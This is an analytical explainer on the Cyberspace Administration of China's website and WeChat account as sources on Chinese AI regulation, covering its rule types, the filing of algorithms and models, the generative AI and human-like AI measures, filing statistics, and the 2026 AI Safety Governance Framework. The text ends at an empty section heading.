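# The Cyberspace Administration of China's Website and WeChat Account as Sources on AI Policy

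## What the two outlets are and what they publish

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's national internet regulator and censor. It also issues many of the rules that companies must follow when they offer artificial intelligence (AI) services to the Chinese public. It publishes through its website, cac.gov.cn (中国网信网), and its account on the messaging platform WeChat, 网信中国. The CAC uses them to publish draft and final rules, explanations, lists of approved AI services and reports on enforcement. They also carry political news and progress reports on censorship campaigns.

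### One office, two names

The CAC began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, a sub-office within the State Council, China's cabinet. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), an analysis from a Stanford University project on Chinese digital policy, traces it to the Communist Party's propaganda system, because its parent office was the government name for the Party's External Propaganda Office. In early 2014 the internet office merged with the staff office of a new Party leading group on cybersecurity, which Xi Jinping chaired. On 26 August 2014, a one-sentence State Council notice formally put the CAC in charge of internet content nationwide, including supervision and enforcement. DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014) gives the text in English and Chinese.

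In March 2018 the Party upgraded the leading group to the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The State Council then described the CAC and the commission's office as one institution with two nameplates and placed it among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee.

In Chinese, the CAC's state name shortens to 国家网信办, where 国家 means "state", and its Party name to 中央网信办, where 中央 means "central". English writing often uses "CAC" for both, which loses a useful clue. The CAC makes rules and imposes fines under its state name. In 2026 it reported on its AI clean-up campaign under the Party name. The clue is imperfect, because the CAC issues opinions and notices under either name.

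The CAC's status as a Party body also affects what it leaves out. Ordinary Chinese agencies publish their internal structure, their budgets and a yearly report on open government information. In 2022 DigiChina found none of these from the CAC, and no channel on its website for requesting information. China's Supreme People's Court had held in 2018 that information from Party bodies generally falls outside the disclosure regulations. The CAC also sometimes released only a summary of a document. A document's absence from the website is therefore weak evidence that it does not exist.

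### The website and the filing portal

The website opened on 31 December 2014. *Cyberspace Administration of China launches official website* (2014), a two-sentence notice from the state news agency Xinhua, gave both the administration's Party name and its state name. In 2022 the website's banner alternated between the Party's hammer and sickle and the State Council's logo. In November 2026 its footer had both names, with the Party name first.

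The website's top menu has a home page and four sections: political news (时政要闻), the CAC's own official business (网信政务), interactive services (互动服务) and special topics (热点专题). None is specifically about AI. The layout roughly follows guidelines from the State Council's General Office (国务院办公厅, 2017), which list the functions of a government website: releasing information, interpreting policy, providing services and interacting with the public. The guidelines probably do not bind the CAC, because they cover governments and their departments and the CAC sits outside the State Council.

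The website's footer names the operator as 国家互联网应急中心, the national computer emergency response centre known in English as CNCERT, with technical support from a company called 长安通信科技. According to The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023), the CAC has direct authority over CNCERT and over TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards.

Providers log in to a separate site, beian.cac.gov.cn, to submit details of their algorithms, but outsiders cannot look anything up there. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compared the Chinese and British systems in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* and found no public tool for searching the Chinese entries. The CAC instead posts batches of approved algorithms as Word files, which readers have to download and combine themselves.

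### The WeChat account

Much less is known about the WeChat account, 网信中国. It is unclear when the CAC opened it, which unit runs it and how often it posts. By 2013 official accounts on Weibo and WeChat had become a third channel for government disclosure, beside spokespeople and websites, according to *国务院25个组成部门过半设“双微” 9个能每天更新*, a Beijing Youth Daily survey of ministries. Yicai Global's *China unveils rules on administration of information services for online public accounts* reported that the CAC's 2017 rules on public accounts urged Party and government bodies to open accounts and publish through them.

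Chinese news sites usually credit the outlet they copied from, so their reprints give some idea of how the CAC's website and WeChat account compare. On 2 September 2026 the CAC published an update on its AI campaign. National Business Daily's reprint, stamped 10:39, credits the WeChat account (每日经济新闻, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作*, 2026). Xinhua's reprint of the same text, stamped 10:44, credits the CAC's website (新华网, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作*, 2026). On 20 November the CAC published a notice of newly approved AI services, stamped 17:00 on its website (国家网信办, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). The financial outlet Yicai credited the WeChat account in a report stamped 17:38 (第一财经, *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案*, 2026).

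So both outlets had the same two items within the hour. The reprints don't show which outlet posted first, because a reprint only gives the latest time at which the original can have appeared. Xinhua's editors draw on both outlets. They credited the WeChat account for a draft rule on 3 July 2026 and the website for a campaign notice on 6 July. These cases don't show whether the CAC ever posts an AI item on only one outlet. Finding out would require a running archive of both.

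Reprints can also be shorter than the original. Yicai kept the November figures but dropped the link to the list of approved services and the notice's second paragraph, which covers what companies must display to users.

### Document types and their legal force

Both outlets publish six kinds of AI document, which can look alike but differ greatly in legal force.

| Type | How to recognise it | Legal force |
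| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft for comment (征求意见稿) | Deadline, email and postal address for comments | None yet |
| Measures or provisions (办法, 规定) | Order number, issuing agencies, date of effect | Binding, below laws and State Council regulations |
| Official interpretation (答记者问, 专家解读) | Questions and answers or an expert commentary on a rule | None of its own |
| Filing announcement (备案公告) | Counts for a period and a link to a list | Records individual approvals |
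| Enforcement notice (通报) | Totals and sample cases | Reports action already taken |
| Guideline, opinion or framework (指引, 意见, 框架) | Advice or policy aims, usually without an order number | Not enforceable by itself |

State Council regulations require agencies to involve the public when they make rules. According to DigiChina, the standard comment period is 30 days, which the CAC often follows but occasionally shortens. 国家网信办's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), which Xinhua reprinted on 3 July 2026, is typical in form. It presents a draft revision of China's general measures on internet information services, with an explanatory note, an email address and a Beijing street address for comments, and a deadline of 2 August. This was the second round of comments on the revision, which the CAC had reworked after public feedback and changes to the Cybersecurity Law. As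 of 2022, the CAC, unlike many agencies, did not publish a yearly rulemaking agenda, so a draft can be the first public sign that a rule is coming.

A recent rule on AI services that imitate human personality went through public comment before it was issued. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration opened consultation on draft Interim Measures* records a 30-day comment period on the draft, from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026 as Order No. 21, effective 15 July, according to the Japanese translation by a Tokyo law firm, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

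A final rule has several dates, and secondary sources do not always cite the same one. The CAC approved the 2023 generative AI measures at an internal meeting on 23 May, and the heads of the CAC and six other agencies signed them on 10 July, according to the opening of 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). *China's New AI Regulations*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, dates their release to 13 July. The measures took effect on 15 August.

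The legal rank of such rules is less certain than the table suggests. The CAC's website classes them as departmental rules (部门规章), the tier that State Council agencies issue, and Pi and colleagues treat them as binding on that basis. But the State Council does not count the CAC among its own agencies. DigiChina notes that the Personal Information Protection Law refers to "CAC provisions" where Chinese statutes usually refer to departmental rules, which may mean that the CAC's rules belong to another category. The doubt seems to matter little in practice for AI, because State Council ministries co-signed the rules of 2023 and 2026, and a company that ignores the filing requirement risks fines and removal from app stores.

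The CAC's interpretations help explain what the rules mean, but their quality varies. Latham & Watkins note that the CAC issued questions and answers with both the generative AI measures and its earlier rules on synthetic media. The CAC also publishes longer commentaries, such as one on the legal principles behind its algorithm rules, which the Washington think tank CSIS lists in *Original Source*. Some explanations add very little. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) quotes a CAC official who gives the purpose of the 2026 measures as sound development and regulated application, which repeats Article 1 almost word for word.

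The CAC can also publish an interpretation in place of a document it withholds. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion and published a short statement with questions and answers, in which an unnamed official listed DiDi's violations but did not explain what had prompted the investigation. The CAC kept the full decision secret on national security grounds.

Enforcement notices show what the CAC is targeting at a given moment, but they are much weaker evidence of how it applies a particular rule. The 2026 AI campaign is part of a long-running series called Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright"). *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (新华网, 2026), Xinhua's reprint of the CAC's report on the first phase, lists failure to file or register AI models first among the campaign's targets. It gives a total of more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents dealt with, but no figure for how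 many had failed to file. The September notice gave a running total of 5.61 million deleted items. The July total was already above 6 million, so the later figure presumably covers only the second phase, although the CAC did not explain this. The CAC named companies such as Huawei and DeepSeek when describing good practice, but masked the names of offending accounts and AI apps. It wrote that platforms had handled the accounts "according to law and agreement", but cited no article of law.

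Guidelines and other non-binding documents can matter more than their form suggests. DigiChina makes the general point that opinions and notices from administrative agencies are not legally enforceable. Technical standards are a separate case, and companies have to take them seriously. Pi and colleagues describe a 2025 national standard on generative AI safety as the de facto benchmark that a large model has to meet to get through filing.

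### Filing and registration

The lists of approved AI services come from two procedures, filing (备案) and registration (登记). Filing applies to a company that offers its own generative AI model to the public, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Registration is a lighter procedure for apps that call a model someone else has already filed. By 31 October 2026, the CAC had counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications.

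*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an undated guide from the industry bureau of the southern city of Guangzhou (广州市工业和信息化局), explains how filing works. The company gets a form from the provincial branch of the CAC, tests its own model and prepares a safety assessment report, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also hands over test accounts, some with its extra content filter on and some with it off, presumably so officials can see what the model produces without the filter. The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the model. If the model passes, the file goes to the national CAC for a second review. A company that passes this review gets a filing number (备案号), and one that fails has to start again.

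The Guangzhou guide does not require a safety assessment report for registration, and successful applicants receive an "online number" (上线编号). The sources disagree about how much checking registration involves. Pi and colleagues describe it as record-keeping without substantive approval beforehand, but according to the Guangzhou guide, officials review both kinds of application before issuing a number and also send both to the national CAC. The CAC's November 2026 notice assigned registration to local offices, and it is the better source on current practice.

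Algorithm filing is an older, separate procedure. Providers file through beian.cac.gov.cn, and their filings feed the algorithm register, which the CAC began publishing in August 2022. The 2022 rules require a provider to file within ten working days of starting its service. That sounds like notification after the fact, but Pi and colleagues describe the Chinese system as a whole as approval before market entry. Their description fits the Guangzhou procedure for large models well, though they found no explicit legal basis for its mix of online forms and repeated in-person testing. 备案 literally means "filing", but for a large model "licensing" would give an English reader a more accurate idea.

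The regulator does not publish most of what companies submit. For each algorithm, it publishes the name and category, the company, the product, a short statement of purpose and the filing number. Generative AI apps already on the market must also show the name of the model they use and its filing or online number, either prominently or on their product page. Users can check these details against the CAC's list.

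## From the first algorithm rules to the generative AI measures, 2021 to 2023

China's regulation of algorithms began in 2021, when regulators issued non-binding guiding opinions on the algorithms behind internet services. Pi and colleagues trace algorithm filing back to these opinions, which also called for severe punishment of any illegal use of algorithms that officials discovered through filing.

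Two binding rules followed. One covers recommendation algorithms, which choose and rank what users see, and the other covers "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video, including deepfakes. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) attributes this early regulation partly to face-swap apps and investigative journalism. The recommendation provisions gave companies new duties over what they recommend and, as Sheehan notes, offered some protection to gig workers with schedules set by algorithms. The deep synthesis provisions required providers to watermark AI-generated content.

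The CAC put both rules on its website in full, and did the same with the generative AI measures of 2023:

| Rule | CAC adopted it | Agency heads signed it | CAC posted it | In force | Agencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation-algorithm provisions | 16 Nov 2021 | 31 Dec 2021 | 4 Jan 2022 | 1 Mar 2022 | 4 |
| Deep synthesis provisions | 3 Nov 2022 | 25 Nov 2022 | 11 Dec 2022 | 10 Jan 2023 | 3 |
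| Generative AI measures | 23 May 2023 | 10 Jul 2023 | 13 Jul 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | 7 |

The website was probably the first place where the public could read these texts, although the evidence is thin. The page for the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) is time-stamped 21:19 on 11 December and lists the website as its source. The URL of the copy on the central government's website contains the next day's date. But both sites have the same date for the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022). Drafts also appeared on the CAC's website. DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), cites a CAC page dated 28 January 2022 as its source.

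The CAC published the final rules first on its website, but it posted each one five to eight weeks after adopting it.

### How the algorithm register works

The recommendation provisions created the algorithm register, and the deep synthesis provisions extended it to generated content. The filing requirement attracted little attention at first, according to Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, and the provisions gave few specifics. Sheehan and Du worked out much of the procedure from screenshots in the filing system's user manual. Pi and colleagues later used the manual together with the CAC's report templates. A filing goes roughly like this:

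1. The company identifies itself on the filing portal. It submits its business licence, its legal representative's identity document and a signed letter of commitment, and names an employee who is responsible for the algorithm.
2. It describes the algorithm. It has to list each open-source and self-built dataset used in training, give the source of the data, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information.
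3. It uploads a security self-assessment. The CAC has seven templates for different kinds of algorithm. Those for recommendation and ranking concentrate on bias, manipulation and user autonomy, and those for generative AI on national security, misinformation and harmful output.
4. It links the algorithm to a product. It explains where users encounter the algorithm, how many use the product each month, what control they have over personalisation and how the product protects minors.
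5. It writes a short text for publication, in non-technical language.
6. If regulators accept the filing, the CAC includes the algorithm in its next published list. The company must report later changes within ten working days, and cancel the filing within twenty working days of closing the service.

The public sees only a short entry for each algorithm. The first in the CAC's August 2022 list is a NetEase algorithm for news notifications. Its stated purpose, which any news app user could have guessed, is to recommend stories that may interest users, based on their past clicks and the tags attached to them.

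In 2022 the registry's web page also linked to slightly longer public filings, usually one page each, but these were not much better. Sheehan and Du quote the filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform. It describes a score that adds search, discussion and dissemination popularity, then multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient".

The CAC publishes less than companies submit, which caused some confusion at first. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants Share Details of Prized Algorithms With Beijing* (2022) reported that the first list contained no code and that it was unclear how much companies had revealed to officials. Sheehan and Du found nothing in the manual to support some observers' assumption that the government now had direct access to the algorithms. They also doubted that the CAC had the expertise to make full use of what it received, citing a report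 that ByteDance staff had to explain their algorithms to CAC officials with metaphors and simplified language.

Digital Policy Alert's *Published Algorithm List in the Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* dates the first list of filed algorithms to 12 August 2022 and counts 30 algorithms on it. They came from 24 companies and all powered consumer services, according to the law firm Linklaters. A list from April 2023 had 39, according to Digital Policy Alert. By August 2024, the seventh batch of deep synthesis algorithms alone had 487 (Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*).

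### What outsiders can learn from the register

Pi and colleagues analysed the entries from the CAC's scattered Word files as a single dataset. To compare the Chinese register with Britain's register of algorithms in government, they also read 17 official Chinese documents, including the rules, the CAC's explanations and all seven self-assessment templates. They examined what each register is designed to do, but did not assess how well it does so.

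By November 2025 they counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities. Generative AI service providers accounted for 67.3% of the entries, and companies supplying generative AI to other businesses accounted for another 20%. Registrations had surged from mid-2023, almost entirely because of generative AI. About three quarters of the entities had registered only one algorithm. Tencent had registered the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19.

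They conclude that the Chinese register works mainly as a form of market approval and much less as a means of transparency. Some app stores, for example, now require a filing number before they list an app. The British register is searchable and gives far more information about each tool, but nobody outside a department checks its entries, and departments face no formal penalty for failing to register a tool.

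It is less clear that the system amounts to market approval for most of the 5,822 entries. Pi and colleagues describe ordinary algorithm filing as an online procedural check and reserve the term "substantive review" for large models. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article published in the newsletter ChinaTalk under the pseudonym Bit Wise, makes the same distinction. Chinese lawyers interviewed for it in 2024 described algorithm filing as largely a formality, and large-model filing as repeated rounds of testing by the authorities. The entries that Pi and colleagues counted seem to come from the algorithm register, while the CAC lists approved large models separately. So the case for calling the system market approval is strongest for large models, which are mostly recorded elsewhere. Pi and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not observe how officials verify a filing.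 The published lists include only successful filings, so they don't show how many were rejected.

The register is more useful for studying the industry as a whole. The research firm Trivium China combined the deep synthesis lists with the separate lists of generative AI services in a spreadsheet, which it published with *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. The spreadsheet had 3,739 generative AI tools by April 2025. Trivium estimated that organisations with ties to the state had registered about 22% of them and foreign companies 0.5%. It had to add the information on state ties itself, through bulk queries of Chinese state databases, and warned of errors.

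These counts depend heavily on how the analyst groups companies. Alibaba and its affiliate Ant rank first in Trivium's count, with 66 tools, but Alibaba is not in Pi and colleagues' top five. The two datasets differ, but the main reason is probably that Alibaba files through many subsidiaries, which Trivium added together and Pi and colleagues appear to have counted separately.

Pi and colleagues found that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model surprised foreign observers in January 2025, first appeared in the register seven months earlier, in the batch of June 2024. A careful reader could therefore have known that DeepSeek had filed a generative algorithm, but nothing in the entry distinguished it from hundreds of others. The register also could not have given notice of the new model, because it generally records a family of models once and does not show later versions, as Qian explains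 in *China's AI Landscape*. Qian analysed more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 and found other limits. The register excludes internal company systems, military research and overseas services, and entries typically appear two to five months after a company files.

Some of the growth in filings may also reflect local subsidies, so the total is a poor measure of innovation. Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues, and Qian reports that a Shanghai district raised its reward for filing AI models from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025.

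### The generative AI measures, from draft to final text

The generative AI measures are the best early case for tracing a rule on the website from draft to final text, because both versions are public and differ substantially. The CAC posted a draft for comment on 11 April 2023, as Baidu and Alibaba were introducing their rivals to ChatGPT. Comments were due by 10 May, according to *Public views sought on new AI draft rules*, a China Daily report (Cao, 2023). The CAC posted the final text at 15:00 on 13 July, with "interim" added to the title.

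The draft had 21 articles and the final text has 24. The table compares the main provisions, using DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) for the draft and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) for the final text.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
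| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public in mainland China is not offered the service |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
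| Security assessment | All services to the public | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' real identity | Provider must require it | No such clause |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No specific ban, but no collection of unnecessary personal information |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
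| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that other laws do not cover | No separate fine |
| Services from abroad | No specific clause | CAC can have non-compliant services blocked |

Most of these changes reduced the burden on companies. Arguably the largest was requiring them to make an effort to ensure that generated content was true rather than guarantee it, which no developer of a language model could have done. The final text also added articles supporting innovation, shared computing power and public training data. Han Kun Law Offices' *平衡与发展* (2023), a commentary published the day after the measures, also interprets the revision as a loosening, but says some of the deleted duties, including real-name checks, could still apply through other laws.

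The final text also adds to the draft. It requires providers to report unlawful output and users' illegal activities to the authorities, and it includes a new clause on foreign services. It also seems to keep more of the draft's duty to disclose than Han Kun suggests, though without the reference to users. The draft required providers, when regulators asked, to supply information that could affect users' trust, including details of their training data and algorithms. Han Kun treats the removal of this clause as a lighter transparency duty. But the law firm Zhong Lun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023), which sets the two versions side by side, matches the clause with the final text's article on inspections. Under that article, providers must explain the source, scale and type of their training data to inspectors, who must keep what they learn confidential.

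The official interpretation explains little of this. The CAC answers nine questions from reporters, and most of the answers repeat the articles almost word for word. The exception is the first, on the background to the measures. It lists the problems that prompted the rule: false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias and discrimination. It also quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to value the development of general AI, foster innovation and guard against risks. This answer is useful evidence of how the CAC wanted to justify the measures politically, but it doesn't explain why the three-month deadline disappeared.

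### Who commented, and why the text changed

Neither the final text nor the answers to reporters mention the draft. They also do not name commenters, give the number of comments or identify which suggestions the CAC accepted. People could comment through the Ministry of Justice's legislation website, by email or by post, so the CAC presumably has a record of the comments.

Han Kun is confident that feedback from the public and industry led the CAC to make many of the changes, including the exemption for research and internal use. This is plausible, since the changes removed duties that companies would have found hard or impossible to meet. But Han Kun cites no submission and no statement by an official, so its account is an inference from the two texts.

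Other ministries may have mattered as much. The CAC published the draft alone, but six more agencies joined it for the final version, including those responsible for economic planning, science and industry. They had an obvious interest in the new articles on innovation and computing power. More agencies had also joined the recommendation provisions after the draft. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) lists "more bureaucracies at the table" first among the changes. Han Kun also points to pressure from American restrictions, which made it difficult for Chinese companies to get advanced chips.

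The dates are consistent with all of these explanations. The CAC adopted the measures on 23 May, only 13 days after comments closed. That is not long to sort through comments and rewrite most of a rule, although officials could have started while comments were still coming in. The heads of the seven agencies signed 48 days later. The CAC did not publish the version it adopted in May, so outsiders cannot tell whether the text changed in response to comments before the adoption or in negotiations with the other agencies afterwards.

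## Filing lists, safety documents and new rules, 2024 to 2026

By the end of 2023, less than five months after the generative AI measures took effect, the CAC had approved 64 services under them. It published its first list of approved services on 2 April 2024. According to DataGuidance's *China*, a short notice on that list, entries include the model's name, the company that filed it, the area where it filed and the filing number. Local CAC offices publish the approvals for their areas, and the national CAC combines them on its website.

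The combined list has kept its original web address. The CAC's notice of 20 November 2026 links to a page with 2 April 2024 in its address. The Guangzhou guide directs companies to the same page and says the CAC updates it regularly. Citations of the list therefore need an access date, because the date in the address is that of the first version.

### How the lists grew

In the first half of 2025 the CAC announced new filings once a quarter. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* dates the January to March notice to 8 April, and Digital Policy Alert's timeline lists the next one on 11 July. The CAC then switched to two-month periods. Digital Policy Alert dates the first of these notices, for July and August, to 10 September 2025 and the next to 11 November. The timeline has no notice for November and December 2025. The notices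 with known dates came out between 8 and 20 days after the period ended, and the November 2026 notice took the longest.

*Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) takes the first three totals from a CAC report on the year 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* confirms the figure for the end of 2024 and adds the number of registered applications. The 2025 figures are from Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and a China Daily report that put the December total at over 700. The source for July and August 2026 is *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) by Yicai (第一财经), which credits the WeChat account.

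| Date | Filed services, total | Newly filed since previous row | Registered applications, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2023 | 64 | – | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | 124 | – |
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 114 | 105 |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | 44 | – |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 93 | 233 |
| December 2025 | Over 700 (748*) | 309* | – |
| 28 February 2026 | 796* | 48 | – |
| 30 April 2026 | 868* | 72 | – |
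| 30 June 2026 | 988* | 120 | 598* |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 124 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 133 | 955 |

The figures with an asterisk come from subtracting each earlier batch from the August 2026 totals. This assumes that the CAC never removed a service from its running total. The result for December 2025, 748, fits the China Daily figure.

Filing has sped up. The CAC approved 133 services in September and October 2026, almost as many as the 137 it approved in the first half of 2025. Registration has recently grown even faster. Digital Policy Alert counted 48 filings and 46 registrations in January and February 2026. In September and October, local offices registered 224 applications. Many of the newest AI products in China therefore seem to be built on a model that another company had already filed.

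Some of the growth may reflect faster processing. Beijing officials introduced one-to-one guidance for companies and cut the average filing time to two months, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), an English news item on a city press conference. Beijing had 216 filed models by the end of February 2026, the most of any city or province and roughly 27% of the national total.

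English reports often call filed services "registered", which can easily mislead readers about these numbers. MLex did this with the 439 filed services of June 2025, and called the 233 registered applications "recorded". Adding the two columns also gives a misleading total, since hundreds of applications may use the same few models.

### What a listing proves

A listing proves that a company completed the filing procedure for a particular service and received a number. Given the procedure in the Guangzhou guide, it is also fairly strong evidence that officials tested the model at least once. But none of the four fields gives the service's launch date, how capable the model is or its test results.

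The lists also group very different services together. Xinhua mentions DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot among the services filed by March 2025, and the next quarter's batch included some from delivery companies. The total of 1,245 counts approved services, so it would be wrong to cite it as the number of Chinese companies able to develop an advanced model.

A service may be missing from the national list because it is a registered application or because the CAC has not yet published the latest batch, so its absence does not necessarily mean that the provider has broken the rules. Local notices can appear before national ones. Related headlines on Yicai's page show that Shanghai and Guangdong both announced newly filed services on 11 November 2026, nine days before the national notice.

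In July 2026 the CAC published a separate notice on seven on-device services for phones. These services run a model on the phone itself, so they don't have to send every request to a company's servers. *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly newsletter of the law firm Merits & Tree, lists the notice among that month's developments. The CAC's total of 124 filings for July and August also includes seven on-device services. These are almost certainly the same seven, so adding the July notice to the two-month total would count them twice. The CAC approved three more on-device services in September and October.

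According to another Yicai headline, from 9 November, Apple had completed filing to extend Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to tablets and laptops. If Apple had to file again for those devices, its earlier approval presumably didn't cover them, so approval may be limited to particular devices. The CAC's notice for September and October mentions a change to one existing filing, which could be Apple's, but does not name the service.

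### Human-like AI services

The same notice counts one "human-like interactive" service (拟人化互动) among the 133. This category comes from the 2026 rules on such services.

The CAC's draft of 27 December 2025, which the news site Huanqiu reprinted in full, covers services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication styles and interact emotionally with users in China. In practice this mainly means AI companions. The draft has 32 articles, and several of them set very concrete duties:

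- After two hours of continuous use, the provider must show a reminder to take a break.
- If a user explicitly talks of carrying out suicide or self-harm, a human must take over the conversation, and the provider must contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
- Minors need a guardian's explicit consent to use emotional companionship services.
- Providers may not simulate the relatives of elderly users.
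- Providers need a user's separate consent to train models on that user's conversations, unless the law provides otherwise.
- Providers must carry out a security assessment when they launch such a service, and also when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

The draft would also have required the CAC and its local offices to review the filing materials every year, and app stores to check a service's assessment and filing status.

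The CAC had drafted the rules alone, but four other agencies joined it in issuing the final text on 10 April 2026. An English summary, *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), shows some of the changes. The draft let users delete their conversation data, and the final measures also let them copy it. The final measures require a system for user appeals, whereas the draft had mentioned appeals only for people whom a provider had wrongly identified as minors. The final measures keep the ban on giving conversation data to third parties without explicit consent, with the same exception for cases covered by other laws.

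The summary doesn't mention the two-hour reminder or the duty to have a human take over. That is weak evidence that the CAC dropped them, because the summary covers only four broad themes. Its English is also unreliable. It alternates between "personified" and "personalized" services, and the second term suggests a rule about tailored recommendations.

The CAC published the final text of this rule 104 days after the draft, close to the 93 days it took for the generative AI measures in 2023. Companies got much longer to prepare, as the rule took effect on 15 July, 96 days after publication, compared with 33 days for the generative AI measures.

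The CAC had begun to count human-like services separately within four months of the rules taking effect, and its September and October figures include a single one. China may have other approved AI companions, because providers may have filed them earlier as ordinary generative AI services, and apps built on someone else's model would go through registration.

### Labelling and the 2026 campaign

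In March 2025, the CAC and three other agencies issued rules on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September that year. The rules expanded the watermarking duty in the deep synthesis provisions. Providers must add visible or audible labels, as well as hidden ones in a file's metadata. These labels are separate from the filing number that an app must display.

The lists clearly cover only part of what Chinese users can find online, and the 2026 clean-up campaign gives a rough idea of how much of the market falls outside them. The campaign's first-phase total of more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents is over six times the 2,200 services and applications that had completed filing or registration by the end of October. The comparison is loose because many of the 14,000 may have had nothing to do with filing. Merits & Tree's newsletter calls them all "AI products" that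 broke the rules, without distinguishing among them.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The filing lists and the campaign deal with services already on the market or about to enter it. For official Chinese thinking about more distant risks, the most useful document on the CAC's website is the AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架). The first version came out in September 2024 and the second in September 2025. The current version is *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026), by TC260 (全国网络安全标准化技术委员会), the cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC's authority.

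TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), Xinhua's reprint of the announcement, credits the WeChat account. The CAC's website has the full document in one file, with the Chinese text followed by an English version.

The committee wrote version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, together with research institutes, companies and other specialist bodies, including the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio website's report on the new version, quotes three experts, two of whom work for the academy and the centre. These two experts' comments are useful as explanations from the drafters' side, but they are not independent assessments.

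The framework sorts risks into three groups: those inherent in AI technology, those that come from its use, and wider knock-on effects. It then gives technical countermeasures for each group, followed by governance measures and safety guidelines for developers, deployers, operators and users. Appendices cover how to grade risks, how to manage AI agents (the longest appendix) and what makes AI trustworthy. According to 央广网, the new version emphasizes grading risks and matching safeguards to the grade more than earlier ones did.

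The committee raises loss of control in the preface, where it writes that AI models already show signs of improving themselves recursively and at an accelerating pace. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's pace and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The last of the framework's five principles is to ensure trustworthy use and prevent loss of control, but the same chapter makes promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). The text is good evidence that a body under the CAC takes loss of control seriously enough to put it in an official document, but it doesn't show that the CAC would delay a model because of it.

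The framework is not binding. It has no chapter on penalties, and the committee says the aim is to build consensus on good practice. Parts of it could still become requirements through technical standards. Tang Ning, of a Chinese cybersecurity industry alliance, told state media that industry bodies could bring users and security companies together to write group standards, and even industry or national ones. A national standard could then serve as a benchmark for filing, as the 2025 standard on generative AI safety does.

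Wang Zhiwei, one of the drafters and an official at the CAC's support centre, said that China urgently needed to fill gaps in routine professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of how well safety guardrails work. A model with a filing number can therefore still have weaknesses that officials do not regularly test for.

The English version helps foreign readers, but they should check important terms against the Chinese. In its table of contents, 衍生, the word for the third group of risks, appears as "secondary" in one chapter and "derivative" in the next. An English reader could take these for two categories.

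### The standards plan of November 2026

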